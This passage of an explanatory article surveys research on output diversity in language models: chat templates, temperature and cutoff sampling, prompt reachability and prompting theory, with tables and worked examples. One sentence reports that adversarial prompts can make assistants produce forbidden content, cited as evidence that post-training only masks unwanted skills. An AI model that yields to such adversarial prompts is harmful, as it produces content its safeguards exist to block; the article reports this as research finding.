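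The root and system levels hold the hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. One of these rules prohibits helping someone make a bomb. The rule against abuse is only a default, so the model should generally roast a user who asks for it. OpenAI says there are relatively few hard rules and more defaults.

An unusual tree or an odd boat name is unlikely to break any rule, so the ranking explains few of the defaults described so far. A user's request is more likely to conflict with the developer's instructions. If the developer of a homework app tells the model to write for ten-year-olds, a user who asks for a dense experimental poem may get a simple one. A model learns to follow the ranking in training, so it may not follow it every time.

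Filters act outside the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists the categories of request that the model's service can decline: cyberattacks, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and other areas of the usage policy. It warns that harmless work can also trigger the last category. Developers can choose to have Anthropic's servers retry some declined requests on the older Claude Sonnet 5, which has a different output distribution.

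A refusal can therefore come from the product a model is deployed in. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Fable 5 includes classifiers that can decline certain requests, but Mythos 5 does not. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the two models have the same capabilities in the later 5.2 versions, but only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use Mythos. Safeguards like these can miss harmful requests and block harmless ones.

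### Which controls have providers withdrawn?

Developers who use a model through an API, an interface for other programs, used to have two controls that a chat app does not offer, but several current models accept neither. One was temperature, which sets how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens. The other was prefilling, in which the developer writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there.

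Anthropic's API has rejected non-default values of temperature, top-p and top-k since Claude Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5. (Top-p and top-k discard unlikely tokens.) The guide recommends steering the model through prompting instead. It adds that a temperature of 0, which some developers used to get the same reply every time, never guaranteed identical outputs. A much milder restriction, listed in Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025, let developers set either temperature or top-p for Claude Opus 4.1, but not both.

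LiteLLM and EvoLink, two outside companies that connect programs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, report similar limits for that model. LiteLLM says OpenAI rejects requests that set a temperature, and EvoLink lists temperature, top-p and token probabilities as removed. Developers can still choose how much the model reasons before it answers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max. Anthropic also offers five levels for Sonnet 5.5. A higher level may change the model's answer, but it doesn't set how widely the sampler draws.

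Without prefilling, developers lose a simple way to vary a model's output, because the opening words of a reply often determine much of what follows. A developer who wanted unusual stories could pick an unusual opening at random and have the model continue it. Sonnet 5.5 returns an error for such a request. Anthropic suggests putting the opening in the user's message instead, but the model may not follow it closely there.

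Without token probabilities, researchers have to estimate an output distribution from repeated calls, which easily miss rare answers. Most of the experiments below use open-weight models, where researchers control the template and sampler and can read every probability.

### What does the chat template do?

Developers usually put post-training examples into a chat template, so the template's markers may themselves come to trigger the assistant's defaults. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Price of Format* by giving five small open post-trained models the same instructions with and without the template. The nine tasks included answering questions, finishing stories and recommending books.

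In one test, a language model was asked for a random news item 1,024 times. The headlines were overwhelmingly about science when the template was used, but also covered subjects such as sport, health and politics when it wasn't.

The plain instruction produced more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average distance in meaning between ten endings to the same short everyday story.

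| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The template made much less difference when the models had to write a sentence from a few given words, such as "hay", "eat" and "horse". The required words probably determine most of the content.

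The loss of variety doesn't depend much on the template's exact markers. When Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless ones in the same layout, the outputs became only slightly more varied. Plain labels for the user and the assistant also left the outputs much less varied than the bare instruction did. With the full template, the models' probabilities were more concentrated from early in the reply, which suggests that the layout of a conversation pushes a model toward a familiar opening.

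Asking for creativity inside the template had mixed results. For a small Llama model, it raised the distance between stories written from creative prompts only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 without the template. The request made the model's travel recommendations more varied, raising their entropy from 2.10 to 3.51, which was higher than without the template. But it made its book recommendations less varied, lowering their entropy from 2.15 to 0.95.

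These results complicate Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes made while a model runs can't fix the narrowing alone. A change of format sometimes doubled the variety without any change to the weights. The weights seem to encode a narrow distribution for text that looks like a chat and a wider one for other text.

But some of the extra variety may come from replies that stray from the task. Yun and colleagues did not measure variety among valid replies alone, and removing the template made the model worse at some tasks. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model with the template and then ran it without, accuracy fell from 39% to 24% on the school mathematics questions in GSM8K and from 31% to 16% on IFEval's format instructions, although it rose from 16% to 30% on the programming problems in HumanEval. In another test, the model wrote 32 replies to each of 805 questions and a reward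 model chose the best. Replies written with the template won more often than those written without it.

The loss of variety isn't inevitable. A version trained on the same data without any template markers gave more varied outputs than the template version on eight of the nine tasks, and solved 44% of the GSM8K questions. Only whoever trains the model can make this change. In a chat app, the provider's software adds the template to every request, and the user can't remove it.

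### Can a higher temperature bring back rare answers?

Temperature changes the probabilities after the model has computed them. At a temperature of $T$, the probability of token $i$ becomes

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal, and lower ones concentrate them on the most likely tokens. Yun and colleagues found that raising the temperature increased variety with or without the template, but much less with it.

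Temperature looks like the right remedy for sharpening in the previous section's example of four boat names. Sharpening cubed the names' probabilities, and a temperature of 3 takes the cube roots, which restores the original 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% exactly.

A real model also gives some probability to every other token. Suppose that each boat name is a single token, and that 10,000 tokens that make no sense as names have a probability of 0.0000001 each. At a temperature of 1, these add up to 0.1%, so a user would see one in about a thousand calls. At a temperature of 3, each token is weighted by the cube root of its probability. This is about 0.0046 for each nonsense token, which adds up to 46 for all 10,000. The weights of the four names add up to only 1.86, so about 96% of draws would be nonsense.

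| Temperature | Kittiwake | Second Wind | Marmalade | Tuesday | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 17% | 2.2% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 21% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 15% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 96% |

Tuesday never reaches 1%. It peaks at about 0.7% near a temperature of 1.75, where 42% of the draws are already nonsense.

The usual repair is a cutoff, which discards unlikely tokens before the sampler draws:

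- Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

Keeping the top four tokens at a temperature of 3 would restore the original distribution and remove the nonsense, but whoever chose the setting would have to know there were exactly four good names. More typical settings discard some of them. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.9 would keep only Kittiwake and Second Wind, and so would a min-p of 0.1.

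### Valid tokens among invalid ones

The boat example is unrealistic because every good name in it is more probable than every nonsense token. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a distribution with this property order-calibrated and tested for it as part of a study of 14 models.

One test forced Qwen3.5-35B to continue a very short story that began with "In" using tokens from far down its ranking. After each forced token, the model finished the story by always choosing the most probable next token. Another language model then scored the story for grammar, sense and overall quality, and the forced token counted as valid if the scores reached 9 out of 10.

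The top-ranked token, "2045", led to a story about the last library. The token ranked 201st, "Obsidian", led to a story about a city where a baker sells loaves of silence, which the judge scored 10. The token ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded", and its story scored 7. The token ranked 507th completed the word "Inebriated" and began a story about a streetlamp drunk on the scent of rain, which scored 10. Even the token ranked 35,007th, "Darth", led to a story that received full marks.

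Good openings therefore sit far down the list with bad ones between them. A cutoff low enough to keep "Inebriated" also keeps "Ineeded".

Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure this with precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that the user can still get after the cutoff. As they moved the cutoff down the ranked list of tokens, precision dropped sharply near the top, while recall was still rising slowly at rank 80,000.

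They then repeated the test over three consecutive tokens, with 100 candidates for each, on ten combinations of a NoveltyBench prompt and a partial reply. They allowed an ideal cutoff, which could be set at a different rank at every point. Even with this cutoff, they had to sacrifice either precision or recall, and the trade-off worsened with each token. Larger models did slightly better overall, but at a fixed precision of 80%, recall stayed low and didn't rise steadily with size.

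The labels are far from perfect, since the judge agreed with people on about 81% of 100 texts. Random errors would mix valid and invalid labels throughout the ranking even if the model had ordered its tokens perfectly. The threshold is also strict. A story that began "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" scored 8 and counted as invalid, although someone looking for an unusual story might well prefer it to the one about the library. Still, the "Obsidian" and "Inebriated" examples don't depend on borderline scores.

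### Why long replies lose more

A small loss at each token becomes a large one over a whole reply. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for replies with many points where a cutoff can exclude nearly all invalid tokens only by also discarding some fixed share of the valid continuations. If the cutoff keeps the whole reply valid with high probability, the share of valid replies still available shrinks exponentially with the number of such points.

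Suppose that reaching 99% precision at a point in the reply always excludes at least 10% of the valid continuations, and that the whole reply must be valid 90% of the time. Since $0.99^{10}$ is about 0.9, precision can fall below 99% at only about ten points. If the reply has 50 points, each of the other 40 or so excludes at least a tenth of the valid continuations, which leaves at most 1.6% of the valid replies. With 100 points, at most 0.008% are left.

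The theorem assumes that the sampler draws every kept token with equal probability. Real samplers use the model's probabilities, so they are much less likely to draw an invalid token from far down the list. They are also very unlikely to draw "Obsidian", so a generous cutoff makes rare openings possible but not common.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues estimated how much variety ordinary cutoffs remove by comparing them with a filter that kept only tokens already labelled valid. They applied the filter only to the first two tokens of each reply. For the cutoffs, they tried many settings and reported the most varied result in which at least 80% of replies were valid.

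| Method | Average distance in meaning |
|---|---|
| Filter using validity labels | 0.40 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| No cutoff | 0.25 |

The averages have wide spreads, from 0.11 to 0.15 on either side. The filter also seems to have drawn from the valid tokens with equal probability, so its lead reflects flatter probabilities as well as better selection. Still, the result shows that changing two tokens at the start can make whole replies more varied, which is the kind of control prefilling used to give developers.

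### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p in 2024 to generate creative text that stays coherent at high temperatures. Their evidence included human ratings that, they said, compared min-p with top-p.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined the data and found that the original paper had left out a third of the human ratings without saying so. The missing ratings were for a second baseline, basic sampling. Nguyen and colleagues later added them to a table, but according to the critique they didn't revise their description of the method, their results or their conclusions to match.

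Comparing sampling methods at a single temperature can also mislead, because each method works best at a different temperature and the one chosen may just suit one of them. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues varied both the temperature and the cutoff, min-p produced more variety than top-p but less than top-k. They tried only four values for min-p and six for top-k, and the spreads overlap heavily, so the result doesn't settle whether min-p or top-k is better, but it gives little support to the idea that min-p solves the problem.

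### When the order is right but the probabilities are too uneven

A model can rank every valid token above every invalid one and still give nearly all the probability to a few valid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a distribution shape-calibrated when each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid replies that continue from it. In the distributions they examined, probability fell steeply over the top few tokens, then much more slowly through a long tail.

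A second theorem covers this problem alone. It assumes that every valid token ranks above every invalid one and that each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the probability of the token ranked just above it. If a temperature keeps nearly all replies valid, diversity must shrink exponentially with the number of points that have more than one valid token. As validity approaches 100%, the upper limit on diversity approaches one that halves with each such point.

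Suppose a reply has ten choices with two valid tokens each, which makes 1,024 valid replies. If each token is a tenth as probable as the one ranked above it, the two valid tokens get 90% and 9% of the probability at each choice, and invalid tokens share the last 1%. About 90% of replies are valid, but the effective number of valid replies is 21. Doubling the temperature changes the valid tokens' shares to 68% and 22%. It also raises the invalid share to 10% at each choice, so about 65% of replies contain an invalid token.

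Banayeeanzade and colleagues checked this on tasks where they could list every valid answer. They asked a small Olmo 3 model for sequences of two, three or four random digits and calculated each sequence's exact probability. The longer the sequence, the more diversity the model lost at the same level of validity.

They also asked Llama 3.1 8B to name a random US state. Ordinary cutoffs fell short of perfect validity and diversity at every setting they tried. A cutoff that kept as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones at each step achieved both once they had tuned the temperature. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and the ordinary methods failed because they didn't cut the list where the valid tokens ended. When a set of random digits also had to satisfy a limit on its sum, matching the number of valid tokens was no longer enough, because some invalid tokens ranked above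 valid ones.

All of these results are for a fixed prompt. A sampler can only flatten the probabilities for that prompt or cut off the low-ranked words, but the user can change the ranking itself by changing the prompt. "Obsidian" ranked 201st after a general request for a story, but would presumably rank much higher if the user asked for a story about a city of black volcanic glass.

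## What can a prompt reach in theory?

The right prompt can make one of the least likely next words the most likely. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) showed this with three older open models, Llama-7B, Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B. The paper drew on control theory, the study of how inputs can steer a system such as an aircraft on autopilot.

In their set-up, a model has to continue a fixed piece of text $x_0$, such as the first half of a sentence from Wikipedia. The user can't alter this text but can put a prompt $u$ of up to $k$ tokens in front of it. In this notation, the reachable set is

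$$R^k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \text{ makes the model continue } u + x_0 \text{ with } y \,\}$$

The model always outputs its most probable next token, so a token counts as reachable only if a prompt can make it the most probable.

Bhargava and colleagues used programs to search for prompts made of any tokens, whether or not the result made sense to a person. The table shows how often the search found a prompt of at most ten tokens.

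| Target token | Reached |
|---|---|
| The token that came next in the original text | over 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | at least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the ranking, each rank equally likely | 46% (Falcon-7B) |

The last test matters most for rare outputs, because nearly every token in a vocabulary is very unlikely after any given text. Among the tokens the search could reach, the starting rank had little effect on the prompt length needed. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer, which no temperature setting could achieve. The true share may be higher than 46%, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists.

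All of these targets are single tokens, though. A prompt that makes "Obsidian" the first word of a story doesn't guarantee a good story. Researchers have since applied control theory to language models more widely, and *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys its use on prompts, weights and internal activations.

### Why longer prompts reach further

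A model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. The tokens affect one another in a step called self-attention. For each position in the text, this step assigns a weight to every token available to that position, with the weights adding up to 1. It then outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens.

The fixed text pushes this output in one direction, and the prompt has to push it toward the target. Let $Y_x$ be the output from the fixed text alone, and $Y_{x,\perp}$ the part of it at right angles to the target. The prompt has to cancel that part. Bhargava and colleagues prove that each prompt token can cancel only a limited amount $\gamma$, so a target is out of reach if, at any position,

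$$\lVert Y_{x,\perp} \rVert > k\gamma$$

The value of $\gamma$ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the maximum size of the vectors. If the left side is 12 and $\gamma$ is 2, no prompt of five tokens or fewer can work. A prompt of six or more tokens might work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The limit rises in proportion to the prompt's length, so a longer prompt leaves fewer targets out of reach. But the theorem covers a single self-attention layer, and a language model has many, with other calculations between them. The bound alone is therefore not enough to determine which replies a whole model can give.

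### Which tasks can a prompt select?

It is much easier to prompt a model to produce one particular token than a lasting pattern, such as a writing style or a series of flips with a loaded coin's odds. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as evidence about which pattern the text follows.

Training text comes from many kinds of source, such as recipes, contracts and arguments between strangers. The best prediction for the next token depends on which kind of source produced the text so far. Genewein and colleagues call each kind of source a task, written $\tau$. An ideal predictor averages the predictions for all the tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the text so far:

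$$P(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

A prompt adds to the text so far, so it can raise or lower the weight of each task but can't introduce a task whose weight was zero. The theory assumes a model large enough, and trained for long enough, to match this ideal predictor. Real language models only approximate it, and post-training changes them further.

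Genewein and colleagues illustrate the theory with coins. Each training sequence contains 100 flips of one coin, whose bias (its probability of landing heads) is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A prompt is a short run of flips, and the model predicts the flips that follow.

Suppose the prompt has $h$ heads and $t$ tails. A coin with bias $\theta$ produces that run with probability $\theta^h(1-\theta)^t$. Every bias was equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule makes the new probability of each bias proportional to the same expression:

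$$P(\theta \mid h, t) \propto \theta^h (1-\theta)^t$$

This is the Beta distribution $\text{Beta}(1+h,\, 1+t)$. It peaks at $h/(h+t)$, and the predicted chance that the next flip is heads is $(1+h)/(2+h+t)$.

A user who wants the model to imitate a coin with a bias of 0.2 can supply flips in that proportion.

| Prompt | Predicted chance of heads | Standard deviation of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.29 |
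| 2 heads, 8 tails | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 20 heads, 80 tails | 0.206 | 0.04 |
| 200 heads, 800 tails | 0.201 | 0.01 |

A long enough prompt brings the prediction as close to 0.2 as the user likes. Genewein and colleagues argue that the same holds for any single task the training data covered.

### Why one prompt can't imitate two coins

Now suppose the user wants a mix. Half of the model's sequences should come from a coin with a bias of 0.2, and the other half from one with a bias of 0.8. The distribution over biases would need two peaks, but no run of flips can produce them. The logarithm of $\theta^h(1-\theta)^t$ is

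$$h \log \theta + t \log(1-\theta)$$

Both terms are concave, meaning they curve downward everywhere (or are zero if $h$ or $t$ is zero). The sum of two concave curves is also concave and can't have two separate peaks. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails puts the peak at 0.5, which describes a fair coin.

On the first flip, a fair coin and the mix both give heads half the time, so the mistake doesn't show yet. It appears after a run of heads, which is strong evidence that the sequence comes from the 0.8 coin. The table gives the chance that the next flip is heads.

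| Heads in a row so far | Mix of two coins | Model without a prompt | Model after a prompt of 3 heads and 3 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The balanced prompt makes these predictions worse than they are with no prompt. By analogy, someone who prompts a model with two ghost stories and two comedies, hoping to get one or the other, might get a comic ghost story every time.

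The analogy is far from exact, because the proof depends on the training data covering every bias evenly. If training had included only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prompt would leave both equally likely. Genewein and colleagues call such exceptions rare and somewhat artificial. They may be more common in written language, because genres differ from one another more than neighbouring biases do.

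They also describe an ideal predictor that treats the prompt as a program for calculating the desired mix. A request such as "pick one of these two styles at random" is somewhat closer to such a program than a list of examples is, but it works only as well as the model can follow it.

A program outside the model can avoid the problem by flipping a real coin before each call and sending either the prompt for the 0.2 coin or the prompt for the 0.8 coin. The outputs then form exactly the required mix, which neither prompt could produce alone.

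### What soft prompts and weight changes add

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on two small networks, a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network), both trained on coin flips. They compared three ways of adapting the networks: trying every possible hard prompt of six flips, tuning a soft prompt of six vectors that don't have to match any token, and changing the weights.

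| Method | Coin with a bias of 0.2 | Mix of 0.2 and 0.8 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Best hard prompt | Below optimal | Below optimal |
| Soft prompt | Optimal | Below optimal |
| Best weight-changing methods | Optimal | Optimal |

Six flips are too few to identify one coin precisely. For example, one head and five tails give a prediction of 0.25 for heads. A soft prompt can carry more information in the same number of positions, because its vectors can put the network into internal states that no flips would produce. Soft prompts also improved the predictions for the mix, but even 25 vectors didn't make them optimal.

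The theory doesn't fully explain soft prompts, though. It describes how a trained predictor responds to ordinary tokens, but a soft prompt made even a transformer with random weights predict both the mix and the original random coins quite well. These predictions quickly got worse after 50 flips, the length used for tuning. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. Chat app users can't supply soft prompts because the app accepts only text.

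### Why most prompts narrow the range

A prompt gives an ideal predictor evidence about its task. Genewein and colleagues show that, on average, this evidence narrows the range of tasks the predictor considers likely. This helps someone who wants one particular style but hinders someone who wants variety.

An unusual prompt can instead make the predictor more uncertain. Suppose that 99% of the coins in training were fair and 1% always landed tails. With no prompt, the predictor is almost certain that a new coin is fair. Each tail in the prompt halves the odds that the coin is fair, so after seven tails the probability of the trick coin is 56%, and the predictor is about as uncertain as it can be about which kind of coin it has. After 14 tails, that probability is over 99% and the uncertainty has nearly vanished again.

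To broaden a model's outputs, a prompt may therefore need to contain evidence against the default, but not so much that it establishes a new default. The next section compares this kind of updating with a formula fitted to prompts with many examples.

### Can a prompt teach a new skill?

The Bayesian theory implies that a prompt can't select a task substantially different from everything in the training data. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.2137 isn't substantially different, because training on coins with similar biases covers it. Nobody can easily tell which tasks differ enough from a large language model's training data, because that data is vast and mostly private.

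In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi reach a similar conclusion from the structure of self-attention. They study prefixes, which are tuned vectors placed before the content at every layer. Any hard prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and any soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a prompt can't do anything that a prefix in the same position can't.

Let $t_i$ be a layer's output at position $i$ without a prefix. A prefix of one vector changes it to

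$$t_i' = a_i v + (1-a_i)\,t_i$$

where $a_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and $v$ is a vector that depends only on the prefix. The prefix takes the same proportion of attention from every token in the content. If the layer weights "dog" twice as heavily as "ball" when it processes the word "it", the ratio stays at two to one whatever the prefix is. A change to the weights can alter that ratio.

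Petrov and colleagues tested what this means in practice on small transformers that process lists of numbers:

- They trained a model only to sort lists in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Changing the weights gave 85% accuracy, while a prefix gave 0%.
- They trained another model on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each number and adding two. Without a prefix, it did each task about a quarter of the time. A suitable prefix made it do any chosen one at least 90% of the time.
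- A larger model trained on those four tasks could also combine two of them. With a prefix, it sorted lists in ascending order and added one to each number with 93% accuracy.
- A prefix couldn't make a model count how often each number appeared in a list. Accuracy was 0%, compared with 92% for a weight change with the same number of adjustable values.

These results suggest that a prompt can elicit rare behaviour that a model can already produce, and can lead it to combine familiar skills in a new way. Writing a contract between two ghosts probably requires only combining familiar skills. Petrov and colleagues predict that a prompt full of translated sentences wouldn't teach a model a language it had never seen.

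Post-training doesn't necessarily remove the skills it discourages. Adversarial prompts can make assistants produce forbidden content, which Petrov and colleagues take as a sign that current methods only mask unwanted skills. Post-training may also only mask the base model's ability to write unusual stories.

The evidence comes from toy models, and the result about attention holds exactly for only one layer. A prefix changes that layer's output, which can then alter attention in the next layer, though less freely than a weight change could. The proof also doesn't cover an instruction that comes after the content. The vectors for such an instruction depend on the content before it, so it might be able to do more than a prefix.

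### Models built to be universal

Some proofs seem to contradict these limits. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), proves that a single transformer with fixed weights can approximate any function in a broad class if it gets the right prompt, and that the same is true of recurrent networks such as LSTMs. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Qiu and colleagues that prompting a suitable transformer is Turing-complete, meaning that prompts can make it carry out any computation a computer can.

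The proofs are compatible because whoever constructs a universal model can choose its weights. Petrov's transformer uses the attention between the content and the prompt to approximate the desired function, so the prompt doesn't need to change the attention between parts of the content. In a simpler construction, Petrov and colleagues store a table of answers in the prompt, and the model looks up the right one.

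An ordinary computer is universal in a similar sense. It can run any program, but only because engineers designed it to treat certain inputs as instructions. The proofs show that a model with fixed weights can be universal, but not that training on internet text produces the necessary weights.

The gap between a purpose-built model and a trained one also affects the comparison of soft and hard prompts. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of ten tokens and gives three-token replies. One hard token has ten possible values, so it can select at most ten replies. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which one soft vector can select any of the $10^3 = 1{,}000$ possible replies.

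LLaMA-7B, an existing model, produced 24,426 different completions when prompted with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn. An incomplete search over single soft vectors found more, with 46,812 different ten-token sequences, but this was still far fewer than the purpose-built model could produce in theory.

### Long replies and short prompts

If a model always chooses its most probable token, each prompt leads to only one reply, so there aren't enough short prompts to produce every possible long reply. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. If a 200-token story has ten sensible choices at each token, there are $10^{200}$ possible stories.

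Random sampling doesn't help much if the user wants one particular story. For any given prompt, at most 100 stories can each have a probability of 1% or more, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for any transformer. But most people who want an unusual story don't need a specific one out of $10^{200}$, so we can't infer much from this limit about whether they will be satisfied.

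They also prove that a short prompt has little effect on the average loss per token of a sufficiently long reply. "Short" here means that the prompt's length grows more slowly than the reply's, for example in proportion to the square root of the reply's length. Once the reply reaches 1,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt makes up only about 1% of the text, so its direct effect on later tokens is small.

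However, a small average change can include a large change at the start. Suppose a prompt makes the first few words of a 1,000-token story $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times more likely and has no direct effect on the rest. The average loss per token falls by only 0.02, but the whole story becomes 485 million times more likely. The model then continues from the unusual opening. The theorem is therefore a more serious obstacle to a late surprise that the opening doesn't lead up to than to an unusual opening.

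Very long prompts have the opposite problem. For any fixed transformer, if the prompt is long enough compared with the reply, the model gives a particular answer nearly the same probability for different questions that have the same length and last token. This happens because the question becomes a tiny part of the text, and Yu and colleagues call it the prompt dominating the answer. They don't calculate how long the prompt would have to be in a commercial model. A trained model can give a short question much more attention than its share of the text, so the effect may begin only at lengths that nobody uses.

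Prompts whose length is proportional to the reply's can avoid both problems, at least for some transformers. Copying fits this pattern because a prompt that contains the text to be copied is at least as long as the reply.

Even then, hard prompts don't make a model universal. Yu and colleagues prove that for some sets of questions, every transformer has at least one set of answers that no single prompt of practical length can make it give. It is easier to find a prompt that gets a particular answer to one question than one that controls the answers to several.

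### Finding a prompt that works

A prompt that works may exist without anyone being able to find it. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a good enough hard prompt exists is NP-complete and that finding the best one is NP-hard. No known method can solve all such problems in a practical amount of time as they get larger. The proof translates a logic puzzle into a transformer and a task, so that a prompt works only if it contains a solution to the puzzle. The result holds even when the task has only one question and one answer.

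But the theorem is about the worst case. Most searches that people care about may be much easier, and the search by Bhargava and colleagues usually succeeded when the target was fairly likely to begin with. That search had access to the models' weights and used them to identify promising changes to a prompt. People who use a commercial model have to judge a prompt by the model's outputs alone.

The best prompt can also look wrong. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, consider a model trained on flips of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.7. A user wants it to imitate the 0.7 coin and can give it ten flips as a prompt. The best prompt is not the obvious choice of seven heads and three tails.

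Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$, while each tail multiplies them by $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. The obvious prompt, with seven heads and three tails, therefore raises the odds by a factor of about 340. A prompt of ten heads raises them by a factor of about 276,000, although the 0.7 coin would produce ten heads in ten flips less than 3% of the time.

The exaggerated prompt works better here because the only alternative is a coin that rarely lands heads. If training had covered every bias evenly, a prompt of ten heads would make the model predict heads with probability 0.92, and the obvious prompt would work much better. A user who doesn't know the training data can't tell which case applies. Similarly, an exaggerated description of a style may work better than a faithful sample in one model and worse in another.

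Wenliang and colleagues found that they couldn't reliably identify the best prompt, even by trying every possible one, when they scored prompts on a limited set of example sequences. Different sets gave different best prompts, and larger sets didn't always help. This often matters little in practice because many prompts scored nearly the same, but it makes it harder to explain why a particular prompt scored best.

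A prompt that works on a few examples may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues prove that a guarantee that covers every model and kind of data requires the number of examples to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, their formula requires about 890,000 examples to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new cases is within ten percentage points of the measured one. Prompts usually need far less testing to be useful, but the theory guarantees little about a prompt tuned on a few dozen cases.

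### Can a prompt set the odds?

Variety often requires a whole set of probabilities to be right, as in the earlier example of the fair die.

The last step of the model's calculation limits which sets of probabilities it can produce. The model computes scores for its whole vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 tokens, from a single vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, so it can't adjust every score independently. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

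Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, tested how closely a prompt can make a model's next-token distribution match a chosen one. They created random target distributions, from ones that put all the probability on one token to ones that spread it evenly over the vocabulary. They tuned prompts of five tokens or vectors to minimise the KL divergence between the target and the model's output. The models included GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B.

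Targets at the two extremes were the easiest to match. The hardest were those in between, where the probability was spread unevenly over many unrelated tokens. These intermediate targets were easier when one token was much more probable than the rest. Soft prompts generally came closer than hard ones but still failed to match some targets.

Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so training on text can't be the whole cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern may come from the transformer design or the softmax, but they didn't settle the question.

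Distributions produced by a language model, even a different one, were easier to match than random distributions with the same spread. This is expected for a model's own outputs, because at least one prompt is known to produce them exactly. A fair die is a less extreme target than most of the random ones, since its outcomes are a small group of similar tokens. But these experiments controlled the probabilities for only one token, and a user who wants a fair choice among plots has to control the probabilities of the many different stories that share each plot.

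## How far do instructions, roles and examples move the outputs?

Most people write prompts by hand rather than search for them with a program. They add an instruction, give the model a role, rule out the obvious answers or paste in examples. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested several of these techniques in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) by asking 12 models what a person could do with a plastic bottle. This is the Alternate Uses Task, which psychologists use to test creative thinking in people.

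Each model answered ten versions of the prompt 100 times each, at its provider's default settings. An automated scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and the score for a reply was the average over its ideas. Haase and colleagues then split the differences between scores into four parts:

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

Here $Y_{mpr}$ is the score of one reply $r$ from model $m$ to prompt $p$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_p$ are the amounts that the model and the prompt each add or subtract on their own. The next term is the additional effect of that particular pairing, and $\epsilon$ is random variation between replies.

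For example, xAI's Grok 4.1 averaged 3.72 across all prompts, and a prompt that assigned a creative role averaged 3.89 across all models, compared with an overall average of about 3.62. If the two effects simply added together, Grok would average 3.99 in that role. It averaged 4.39, so the pairing added another 0.40.

| Source of the differences | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
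| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Pairing of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated draws | 11% | 34% |

The choice of prompt affected originality almost as much as the choice of model. It had little effect on the number of ideas, but none of the prompts asked for more or fewer.

### Which instructions and roles helped?

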